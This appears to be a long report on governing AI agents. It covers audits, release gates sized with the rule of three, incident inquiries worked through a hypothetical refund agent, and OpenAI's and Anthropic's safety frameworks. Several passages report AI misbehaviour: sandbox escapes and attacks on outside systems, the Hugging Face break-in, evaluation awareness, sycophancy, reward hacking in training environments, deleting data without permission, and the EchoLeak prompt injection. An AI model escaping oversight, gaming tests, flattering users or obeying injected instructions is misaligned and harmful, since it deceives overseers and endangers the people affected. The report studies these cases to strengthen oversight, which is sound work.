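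Voluntary audits should begin sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

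*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

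The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they might audit against. They can review the design of the controls immediately, but they will need months of records to judge how the controls operate. Their role is also unclear. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". An auditor who helps with the monitoring becomes one of the controls and can no longer judge them independently.

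### What an auditor can establish

An auditor with enough access can establish that a control existed on a given date, that its design addresses the stated risk, and that it worked in the cases examined. The auditor can also repeat the company's tests instead of trusting its reports, and compare records the company keeps separately, such as the gateway's log and the bank's statements.

The size of the sample limits what those findings can show. If an auditor examines 60 of the retailer's tier 3 refunds and finds a proper approval for every one, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. At 100 such requests a day, that would be about 1,800 missing approvals a year. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the auditor would need to examine about 300 refunds and find that all were properly approved.

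Testing a sample cannot show that a control will stop an attack nobody has thought of. It also cannot show that a monitor has missed nothing, because missed cases leave no alerts to examine. An auditor cannot decide how much risk the retailer should accept. An audit report also describes the past. If the supplier updates the agent's model the following week, the approvals in the auditor's sample came from a system the retailer no longer runs.

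## Deciding whether to release, widen or withdraw a system

When the supplier updates the agent's model, someone has to decide whether the new version may run. Governance gates specify in advance who makes that decision, what evidence they need and what criterion they apply.

### Seven gates

The refund agent needs gates from the first proposal to its retirement:

| Gate | Evidence | Criterion fixed in advance | Who can refuse |
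|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the use | Hazard analysis; a risk tier for each action | Software enforces the limits on every tier 3 and 4 action; one fault can cost at most €200,000 | Head of payments |
| Pre-release tests | A replay of past requests; tests of each control | At most 10 harmful actions in 17,000; every control reaches its pass mark | Head of security |
| Limited release | Staff checks of every refund for two weeks | Fewer than five harmful refunds in 2,800 | Payments manager |
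| Wider release | Staff checks of 20,000 refunds | At most 12 harmful refunds | Head of payments |
| Significant change | The pre-release tests, on the old version and the new one | The original limits, and no more harm than the old version | Head of payments or head of security |
| Periodic renewal | A year of incidents, drills and changes | Approval lapses after 12 months unless someone renews it | Internal audit |
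| Withdrawal | Confirmed losses; notices from the supplier | Losses above €800 a day for a month, or the end of the supplier's support | Payments manager, who can suspend the agent alone |

Nobody listed in the last column should have a bonus that depends on the launch. The payment software can enforce the gates by accepting calls only from agent versions with a current approval. If staff forget to renew an approval, the agent will stop working, so the software should warn them two months before it expires.

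The hypothetical lender should wait longer than six months before its first renewal, because loans take a year or more to go bad and at six months there would be almost no outcomes to examine.

Teams are most likely to skip the gate for significant changes, because changes are frequent and most look minor. The retailer should list in advance which changes count as significant, such as a new model version, a new tool or a new group of customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, has a similar list. It includes letting customers fine-tune an existing model, releasing its weights and adding significant features, when such a change means the earlier review no longer applies.

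To withdraw the agent, staff have to revoke its credentials, or it may still be able to pay refunds. They also have to remove its access to support tickets and keep its logs for later disputes.

### How many trials a criterion needs

If each action has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

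*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harmful refunds could still be 1.5%, or 300 a day, after 200 clean trials. The retailer needs about 6,000 clean trials to show that fewer than 1 action in 2,000 is harmful.

The refund agent would almost certainly fail that test. Its true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 2,000, so 6,000 trials would produce three on average. Even an agent five times safer would fail 45% of the time. The limit therefore must be looser than the rate the team expects, and the test should allow for a few failures.

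Suppose the retailer will tolerate 1 harmful action in 1,000, which would cost it €800 a day. It could choose any of these tests:

| Harmful actions allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

An agent at the limit passes each of the four tests about 5% of the time. A good agent is more likely to pass the longer tests. At €1 per check, the longest test costs €17,000. It would pay for itself in about two weeks if it kept out an agent with a rate of 1 in 500, which would lose €1,200 a day more than the expected agent.

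Testing can't show that a disaster is rare enough. To show that the chance of the €2 million overnight fraud is below 1 in 10,000 a day, the retailer would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. The retailer has to rely on the hourly payment cap instead.

### When test cases differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers reword 60 messages 100 times each, they have 6,000 trials but may learn little more than they would from the original 60.

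A test can also leave out a whole type of request. Suppose 5% of customers send photographs of damaged goods, the test includes no photographs, and the agent mishandles 1 in 50 of them. That produces 1 harmful action in 1,000 overall, which is the retailer's entire allowance. Running more trials without photographs would not reveal the problem.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models could cheat on extremely difficult hacking tasks by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. At its highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against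 outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly.

Astra made no attacks in OpenAI's own test, but OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect every limit. AISI's figures are also an uncertain guide to Astra's real behaviour, because it often considered that the targets might be simulated.

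Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better or worse than they otherwise would. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

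OpenAI ran a more realistic test by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, or 55 per million. The monitor may also have missed some cases.

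Both models worked on the same tasks, so comparing their rates is more informative than looking at either rate alone. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in July's sandbox escape, so having half its rate is not enough to justify a release. The retailer should likewise require a new version to meet the original limit, as well as comparing it with the old version.

### A staged release of the refund agent

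Live refunds are the trials most certain to resemble real use. The retailer can release the agent in stages, with a payment cap that grows at each one:

| Stage | Refunds a day | Hourly cap | Length | What staff check | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 200 | €1,000 | 14 days | Every refund | 5 harmful refunds |
| Wider | 2,000 | €10,000 | 10 days | Every refund | 13 harmful refunds |
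| Half | 10,000 | €50,000 | 7 days | 500 a day at random | 6 harmful refunds in the sample, or a high-severity alert that nobody answers within 5 minutes |
| Full | 20,000 | €100,000 | Until renewal | A smaller random sample | The withdrawal criteria |

A single payment with no gateway record, or a leak of customer records, stops the release at any stage. The software should choose at random which requests go to the agent, because staff might give the agent the easy ones.

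**The limited stage** is meant to detect whether the agent performs much worse in use than in tests. An agent with the expected rate would cause one or two harmful refunds in 2,800, and would reach the five that trigger a stop only about 1% of the time. An agent ten times worse would almost certainly reach five, typically within a week. But an agent twice as bad as expected would reach five only 15% of the time, so passing this stage doesn't show that the agent meets the limit. The low cap also limits the loss from even a two-hour fault to about €2,000.

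The wider stage measures the rate of harmful refunds. The agent passes if it makes no more than 12 in 20,000, since 12 would put the upper bound on its rate just under 1 in 1,000. An agent with the expected rate has a 79% chance of passing. An agent with a rate of 1 in 500 would typically make its 13th harmful refund on the fourth day, when the retailer would have lost about €520. Checking every refund takes 67 hours of work a day, but staff would need 167 hours to process the same refunds themselves.

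Some harm takes time to appear. If the warehouse needs five days to open a parcel and find the old jumper, the head of payments has to move the decision from day 10 to day 15, and the agent should stay at 2,000 refunds a day until then.

A good agent fails this stage about one time in five, so the team will want to try again. But repeating the test until the agent passes would let through more agents that should fail. An agent right at the 1 in 1,000 limit has a 4% chance of passing a single test, but an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. If the team finds no fault to repair, it should extend the test and keep the earlier refunds in the count.

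**At half volume**, the main question is whether people can keep up with the alerts and tier 3 approvals. Both increase with the number of refunds, and a payments manager who coped at 2,000 refunds a day may not cope at 10,000.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update had passed most of its tests, but it made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

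OpenAI had evaluated the model on sets of prepared questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

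Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and launched the model because users in the trial had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

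The user trial was a poor check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's user trials relied partly on the same kind of rating. This created a common-cause failure between training and the release gate, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, since an agent that paid every claim would score well.

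A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI had already had a chance to notice the problem in the small trial. Running the same measurements for longer might only have produced more positive results.

OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately. Its early assessment was that each looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. A gate for changes therefore has to include tests of the combined version that will go live.

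Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and user trials look good. It also said it might add a trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback.

Giving testers' judgement formal weight is the most useful of these changes, but it needs a procedure. The retailer could let any two of its five hands-on testers delay a release by a week, during which the team has to write a test for what worries them. If the testers find that the agent "gives in too easily", the team could send it 500 invalid claims from angry customers and count how many it pays.

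### Anthropic's re-certification of its training environments

A gate can also apply to what a model is trained on. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment has a flaw that lets the model score well without doing the work, training can teach the model to cheat.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could be used in training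 again.

Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments already in production, for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. This is a strong argument for making approvals expire. Some environments may have passed an earlier review that was too weak, and others may have broken later, but periodic renewal can catch both.

The figure doesn't show how many flawed environments remain. Anthropic acknowledges that some still get past its checks, and even a few could matter. In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In hacking simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

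The freeze covered training environments, but that spring's broader security work largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where July's three incidents began. If the inventory of environments is incomplete, a re-certification can miss the most dangerous one.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Exit criteria are better than an end date because a team can reach an end date with the work unfinished.

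### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

AI laboratories write their own release frameworks for the most serious risks. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

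OpenAI staff test a model and submit a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the model has reached a capability threshold, a second report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose further safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can warn against a decision but cannot block it. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them.

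The criterion is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that this is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor.

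Astra was the first test of OpenAI's framework at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework commits OpenAI to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

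OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the July escape. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI now classed Astra as Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, initially allowing only a small group of testers to use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work.

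These delays were costly, which suggests that the framework influences OpenAI's decisions. But the release came less than four weeks after the first warning, and the leaders who bore the cost of the delays also decided when to end them. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still describing a broader revision as future work.

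### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

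Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

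Competition was also a factor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some firm requirements with public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. It also commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic (2026) lists later amendments, including one clarifying that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate and another letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

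In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to seriously interfere with its business.

The ambiguity of the thresholds is a serious problem, because nobody can apply a criterion they can't measure. That justifies assuming the worse answer when tests are unclear, as Anthropic says it did, but it doesn't justify removing the consequence. The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, because the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and its rivals continue. But Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back.

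Anthropic changed the policy openly, before its models reached the higher levels, and rejected the easier option of defining those levels so that it could meet them. But if a company can rewrite a criterion as its models approach it, the criterion is only a plan and doesn't bind the company. Anthropic's freeze in April shows that it will still stop some work without a binding rule, though outsiders can no longer predict when.

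The retailer's gates have the same weakness if the head of payments can raise the limit from 12 harmful refunds to 20 on the day of the decision. The retailer could require the board to approve any change to a criterion, and apply the change only to later releases. AI laboratories would need an outside body to hold them to a similar rule, but the Illinois audits leave the framework itself to the developer.

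### Use before release

A release gate does not prevent harm that a system causes before anyone proposes to release it. The model mainly responsible for OpenAI's July escape was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. It escaped during a test of its abilities, after OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI's framework already applies to important agents that only employees use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, if the model has High cybersecurity capability. But a company has to test a model to find out how capable it is, and the test itself can be dangerous.

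OpenAI added a gate before internal use of Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests, and then went through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which Astra uses tools.

The developer's test copy of the refund agent poses the same problem for the retailer. The first gate should therefore come before any copy of the agent receives a credential that can move real money or open real customer records, even for an afternoon's test.

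## How to judge the controls after an incident

The evidence for the next governance gate should include what went wrong last time. The size of a loss is a poor guide to that. A small loss can hide a control that never worked, and a large one can occur even though most controls did their job. An inquiry therefore has to judge each control separately, in six steps:

1. Preserve the records and check that they are genuine.
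2. Build a timeline of what happened and who knew it at each moment.
3. List every control that should have mattered.
4. Give each control a verdict.
5. Test the explanation against the records.
6. Give each change an owner, a deadline and a test.

Suppose fraudsters phone the refund agent one Saturday and falsely claim that their parcels never arrived. In six hours they collect 400 refunds of €150 each, spread over 100 bank accounts, and the retailer loses €60,000.

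### Records and the timeline

Investigators first copy the agent's log, the gateway's log, the payment ledger and the call recordings to storage that nobody involved can alter. They then compare records from separate sources, because a log can be incomplete or false. In the outside inquiry into OpenAI's July incident, 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined were fake, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

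Evidence can also disappear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored nothing for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. The retailer should therefore ask its supplier to preserve records on the first day of the inquiry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a web page that misled an agent may also have changed or vanished, so the log's copy may be the only evidence of what the agent read.

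The timeline for the Saturday fraud might look like this:

| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | The fraudsters ask for three refunds of €450; the gateway holds them and a reviewer refuses all three | The reviewer |
| 09:00 | The agent pays the first false refund | Nobody at the retailer |
| 11:00 | A statistical test raises an alert because lost-parcel claims are at three times their usual rate | The payments manager |
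| 11:10 | The manager closes the alert, because the carrier has warned of delays | The payments manager |
| 15:00 | A bank phones about suspicious refunds, and the manager suspends all lost-parcel refunds | The payments manager and the bank |

Without the last column, the investigators could easily assume that the manager knew about the three refused claims when closing the alert.

### Five verdicts

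| Verdict | Meaning | Control in the Saturday fraud | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The organisation had no such control | A check of lost-parcel claims against the carrier's delivery records | Build it, if it is worth the cost |
| Present but not applied to this activity | The control existed but did not cover what happened | The monitor that reads customers' messages, which does not cover telephone calls | Extend its coverage |
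| Applied and failed | The control covered the activity and let the harm through | The rule that flags five refunds to one account; each account received four | Redesign it |
| Worked but not acted on | The control gave a correct warning and nobody stopped the harm | The 11:00 alert | Improve the alert, or the procedure for answering it |
| Worked | The control did its job | Human approval above €200, which stopped three claims; the suspension at 15:00 | Keep it |

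If the retailer wrote only "monitoring failed", it might buy a more accurate monitor that still didn't cover telephone calls. The verdicts also distinguish whether a control met its specification from whether it was effective. The five-refund rule met its specification but was ineffective against this fraud.

"Absent" is the easiest verdict to overuse, because reviewers can always name another missing control. The retailer, for example, also lacked voice recognition and identity checks. Energy Safety Canada's *Causal Reasoning* objects to explaining accidents by what was missing, since something that didn't happen can't have caused the outcome. That is a good reason to follow each "absent" with an account of what staff did instead. At the retailer, the designers had taken customers' word about lost parcels because the carrier's delivery records arrive a day late. Holding lost-parcel refunds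 for a day is then a fairly obvious fix.

Checking the controls this way is a form of barrier analysis, a method from industrial safety. The analyst names the hazard and what it could harm, lists the barriers between them, and establishes how each one performed. The method is quick, and the list makes it harder to forget a control that nobody has complained about. But it treats the barriers as separate, and it tends to establish how each one performed without explaining why. It would show that the manager closed a correct alert, but not why a competent person did so.

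### Why each decision made sense

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, the theory behind STPA), a method for finding out why controls failed to prevent an incident. The analysts identify the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, map who controls whom, and set out the events. They examine the technical failure, then work up the control structure one level at a time. At each level they record each person's or organisation's responsibilities, actions, beliefs and pressures. They also look at communication between the levels and at how the controls had weakened over time before they make recommendations.

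MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. A list of failed barriers might have ended with the crew's failure to check the runway's heading against the compass. The CAST analysis also includes a taxi route change, due to construction, that the crew's chart did not show. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline's internal process left it out of the crew's flight papers. One controller was doing two jobs because the rule requiring two controllers existed only as verbal guidance.

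For the Saturday fraud, the analysts would start with the payments manager. The same alert had gone off on nine of the last ten Saturdays, always because of late deliveries, and the carrier had announced delays that morning. The reviewer who refused the three €450 claims had no way to attach a warning to the alert. One level up, the head of payments had let the agent start answering telephone calls without passing a governance gate, because the retailer's list of significant changes covered new models, tools and groups of customers but not new channels.

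These findings support showing recent refusals beside each alert and adding channels to the list, changes that the verdicts alone would not suggest. But CAST takes far longer than barrier analysis, and an analyst can always find another level to blame. The retailer could use barrier analysis for every incident and save CAST for those where nobody acted on a warning or a control didn't cover the activity, since the causes of those incidents are mostly organisational.

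### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who know how events ended overestimate how predictable the ending was. In an experiment published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Participants who had read that the British won gave that outcome a 57% chance on average, compared with 34% among those who did not know the result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the bias remained.

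Outcome bias is the related habit of judging a decision by its result. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in medical cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent.

Leveson analyses a real accident report that has the same fault. A chemical tank overflowed and injured several workers after an operator had switched off its high-level alarm. According to the report, the evidence "should have been sufficient" to show that the tank was filling. But the control panel showed the valve closed, the flow meter showed no flow, and a second alarm, set at a lower level, had not sounded because it was broken. The high-level alarm did sound, but it gave a nuisance warning about once a month and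 had never signalled a serious problem.

The report recommended reinforcing operators' duty to respond to alarms. Leveson instead suggests showing operators the valve's real position, because the panel displayed only the last command sent to the valve. She also uses safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that is available somewhere and data that a busy person can observe. The refused claims were available to the payments manager, but they were in a database the manager had no reason to open.

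The retailer can test its judgement of the manager by showing ten other managers the 11:00 alert as it appeared that morning, mixed with nine old alerts, without saying which one signalled the fraud. If eight of them suspend payments, the manager on duty made an unusual mistake. If only one does, the alert was probably at fault. People in a test are likely to be more suspicious than usual, so the result would make the alert look more effective than it was.

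### Claims that a new control would have caught it

After an incident, somebody usually claims that a new control would have caught it, as OpenAI did of its expanded monitoring. To test such a claim, the retailer should fix the rule in writing and run it over a year of old records, giving it only the data that existed at each moment. Two possible rules might perform like this:

| Rule | First alert on the day | False refunds paid by then | False alarms in the previous year |
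|---|---|---|---|
| A second lost-parcel refund to one account within 30 days | 09:01 | €300 | 2,200 |
| Ten such accounts within one hour | 09:33 | €5,700 | 4 |

The first rule catches the fraud almost at once, but it also causes six false alarms a day. A manager who closed the 11:00 alert would probably have closed this one too. The second rule is more likely to have helped. If the manager had acted on its alert within ten minutes, the retailer would have lost about €7,400.

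That still isn't strong evidence, because the team chose the number ten after seeing the fraud. A fairer test is whether the rule catches earlier frauds the team didn't use to design it. A replay also can't show how people would respond to the rule. Someone who worked out the limit could use nine accounts an hour and still take €5,400.

Investigators should test their explanation of the incident in a similar way. Why-Because Analysis, another method for studying accidents, treats one event as a cause of another only if the other would not have happened without it. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* estimates that this takes roughly two to ten such checks for each item on the list of possible factors. If the manager had suspended payments at 11:10, the retailer would already have lost about €22,000. The decision to close the alert therefore explains about €38,000 of the loss, and the rest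 has other causes.

The check can mislead when there is a second route to the same harm. If the retailer had not taken claims by telephone, the fraudsters might have claimed on the website instead. The telephone gap would then fail the check, even though the money left through it.

Changes can be neglected once the inquiry is over, so each one needs a named person and a deadline. For example, an engineer might have until the end of the month to extend the monitor to telephone calls. The change is complete only when the security team has tested the monitor with planted false calls and it has reached its usual pass mark.

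### Luck and the Chinese ship

The Saturday fraud ended because a bank employee noticed it. The retailer had no arrangement with the bank, so its controls deserve no credit for the discovery. At €10,000 an hour, the fraud could have taken another €420,000 by nine o'clock on Monday, more than twice the €200,000 the retailer allows for any one fault. The inquiry should record this potential loss beside the actual loss.

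Luck is harder to recognise when no harm occurs. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary of CNN's story in *The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026), planes were in the air and a boarding party was ready when officials realised that AI had generated the report. A chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts and drawn the wrong conclusion about the cargo.

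The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and describes the mistake as an analyst's. The mistake could have been both the chatbot's and an analyst's if the analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, which would mean that a human check existed and failed.

Officials discovered the error before anyone boarded the ship, but the public accounts don't explain how, so Churchill's conclusion that nothing checked the report before the military acted on it may be wrong. If a routine review made officials ask where the report came from, a control worked, though dangerously late. If somebody happened to recognise a chatbot's style, the military was lucky and lacks a control it needs. Until investigators know how the error was found, they should not judge whether a control worked.

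Many organisations would not record such an event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, and that no widely adopted system collects near misses. No organisation can investigate every near miss, and according to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), regulators think operators should clearly prioritise which ones to examine. The retailer could investigate any near miss that might plausibly have cost more than €200,000.

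### Incidents that nobody finds

An inquiry can begin only once somebody notices an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sometimes someone outside the organisation discovers the incident. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked another company. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, says a review identified cases in which models had taken offensive actions against real systems.

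Organisations can estimate how many incidents they have missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Biologists count fish similarly, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

*estimated total = found by method A × found by method B ÷ found by both*

Suppose the retailer's monitor finds 30 frauds in a year, complaints from customers and banks reveal 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12, or 50. The two lists together contain 38 different frauds, so about 12 went unnoticed. The true number is probably higher, because frauds that are hard for the monitor to detect tend to be hard for customers and banks to notice too.

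### Investigating an agent's behaviour

When an agent misbehaves, investigators also need to explain why. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" for faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

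EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then repaired. A hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record does not show whether Copilot mistook the instruction for a genuine request or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults need different repairs, and investigators need the activity log and the model's written reasoning to tell them apart. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

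METR proposed a fuller inquiry in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. The inquiry should answer questions such as these:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
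- How did the agents' reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did they deceive people or collude with one another?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?
- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Would the developer's planned repairs reliably remove the cause?

An agent may have stopped only because it ran out of opportunities, so investigators need to rerun the models in similar situations to find out whether it would have behaved worse. METR wants investigators to be able to do this, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For deeper inquiries, it suggests retraining the models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

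A customer such as the retailer could answer few of these questions alone, because the supplier holds the model and its training data. The customer's contract should require the supplier to help. Research offers limited guidance on the rest, and Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

### Who should investigate

A company's own staff can start investigating immediately and know the system best. But Ezell and colleagues warn that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Staff may also have to judge their own managers.

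Outside investigations take longer, and METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could last weeks or months. It suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting scheme is similarly staged, with the likely cause reported first and the definitive cause in a final report. Staged reporting is a sensible compromise as long as nobody treats the early account as settled.

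Confidentiality is the harder obstacle. Records can contain customers' private messages, trade secrets and security flaws that other attackers could use. This is a good reason to limit what investigators publish, but a weaker one for limiting what they see. Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which includes a statement about what OpenAI had redacted. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page praised the investigators but called their terms of access extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after an air crash, imposed by law if companies refuse.

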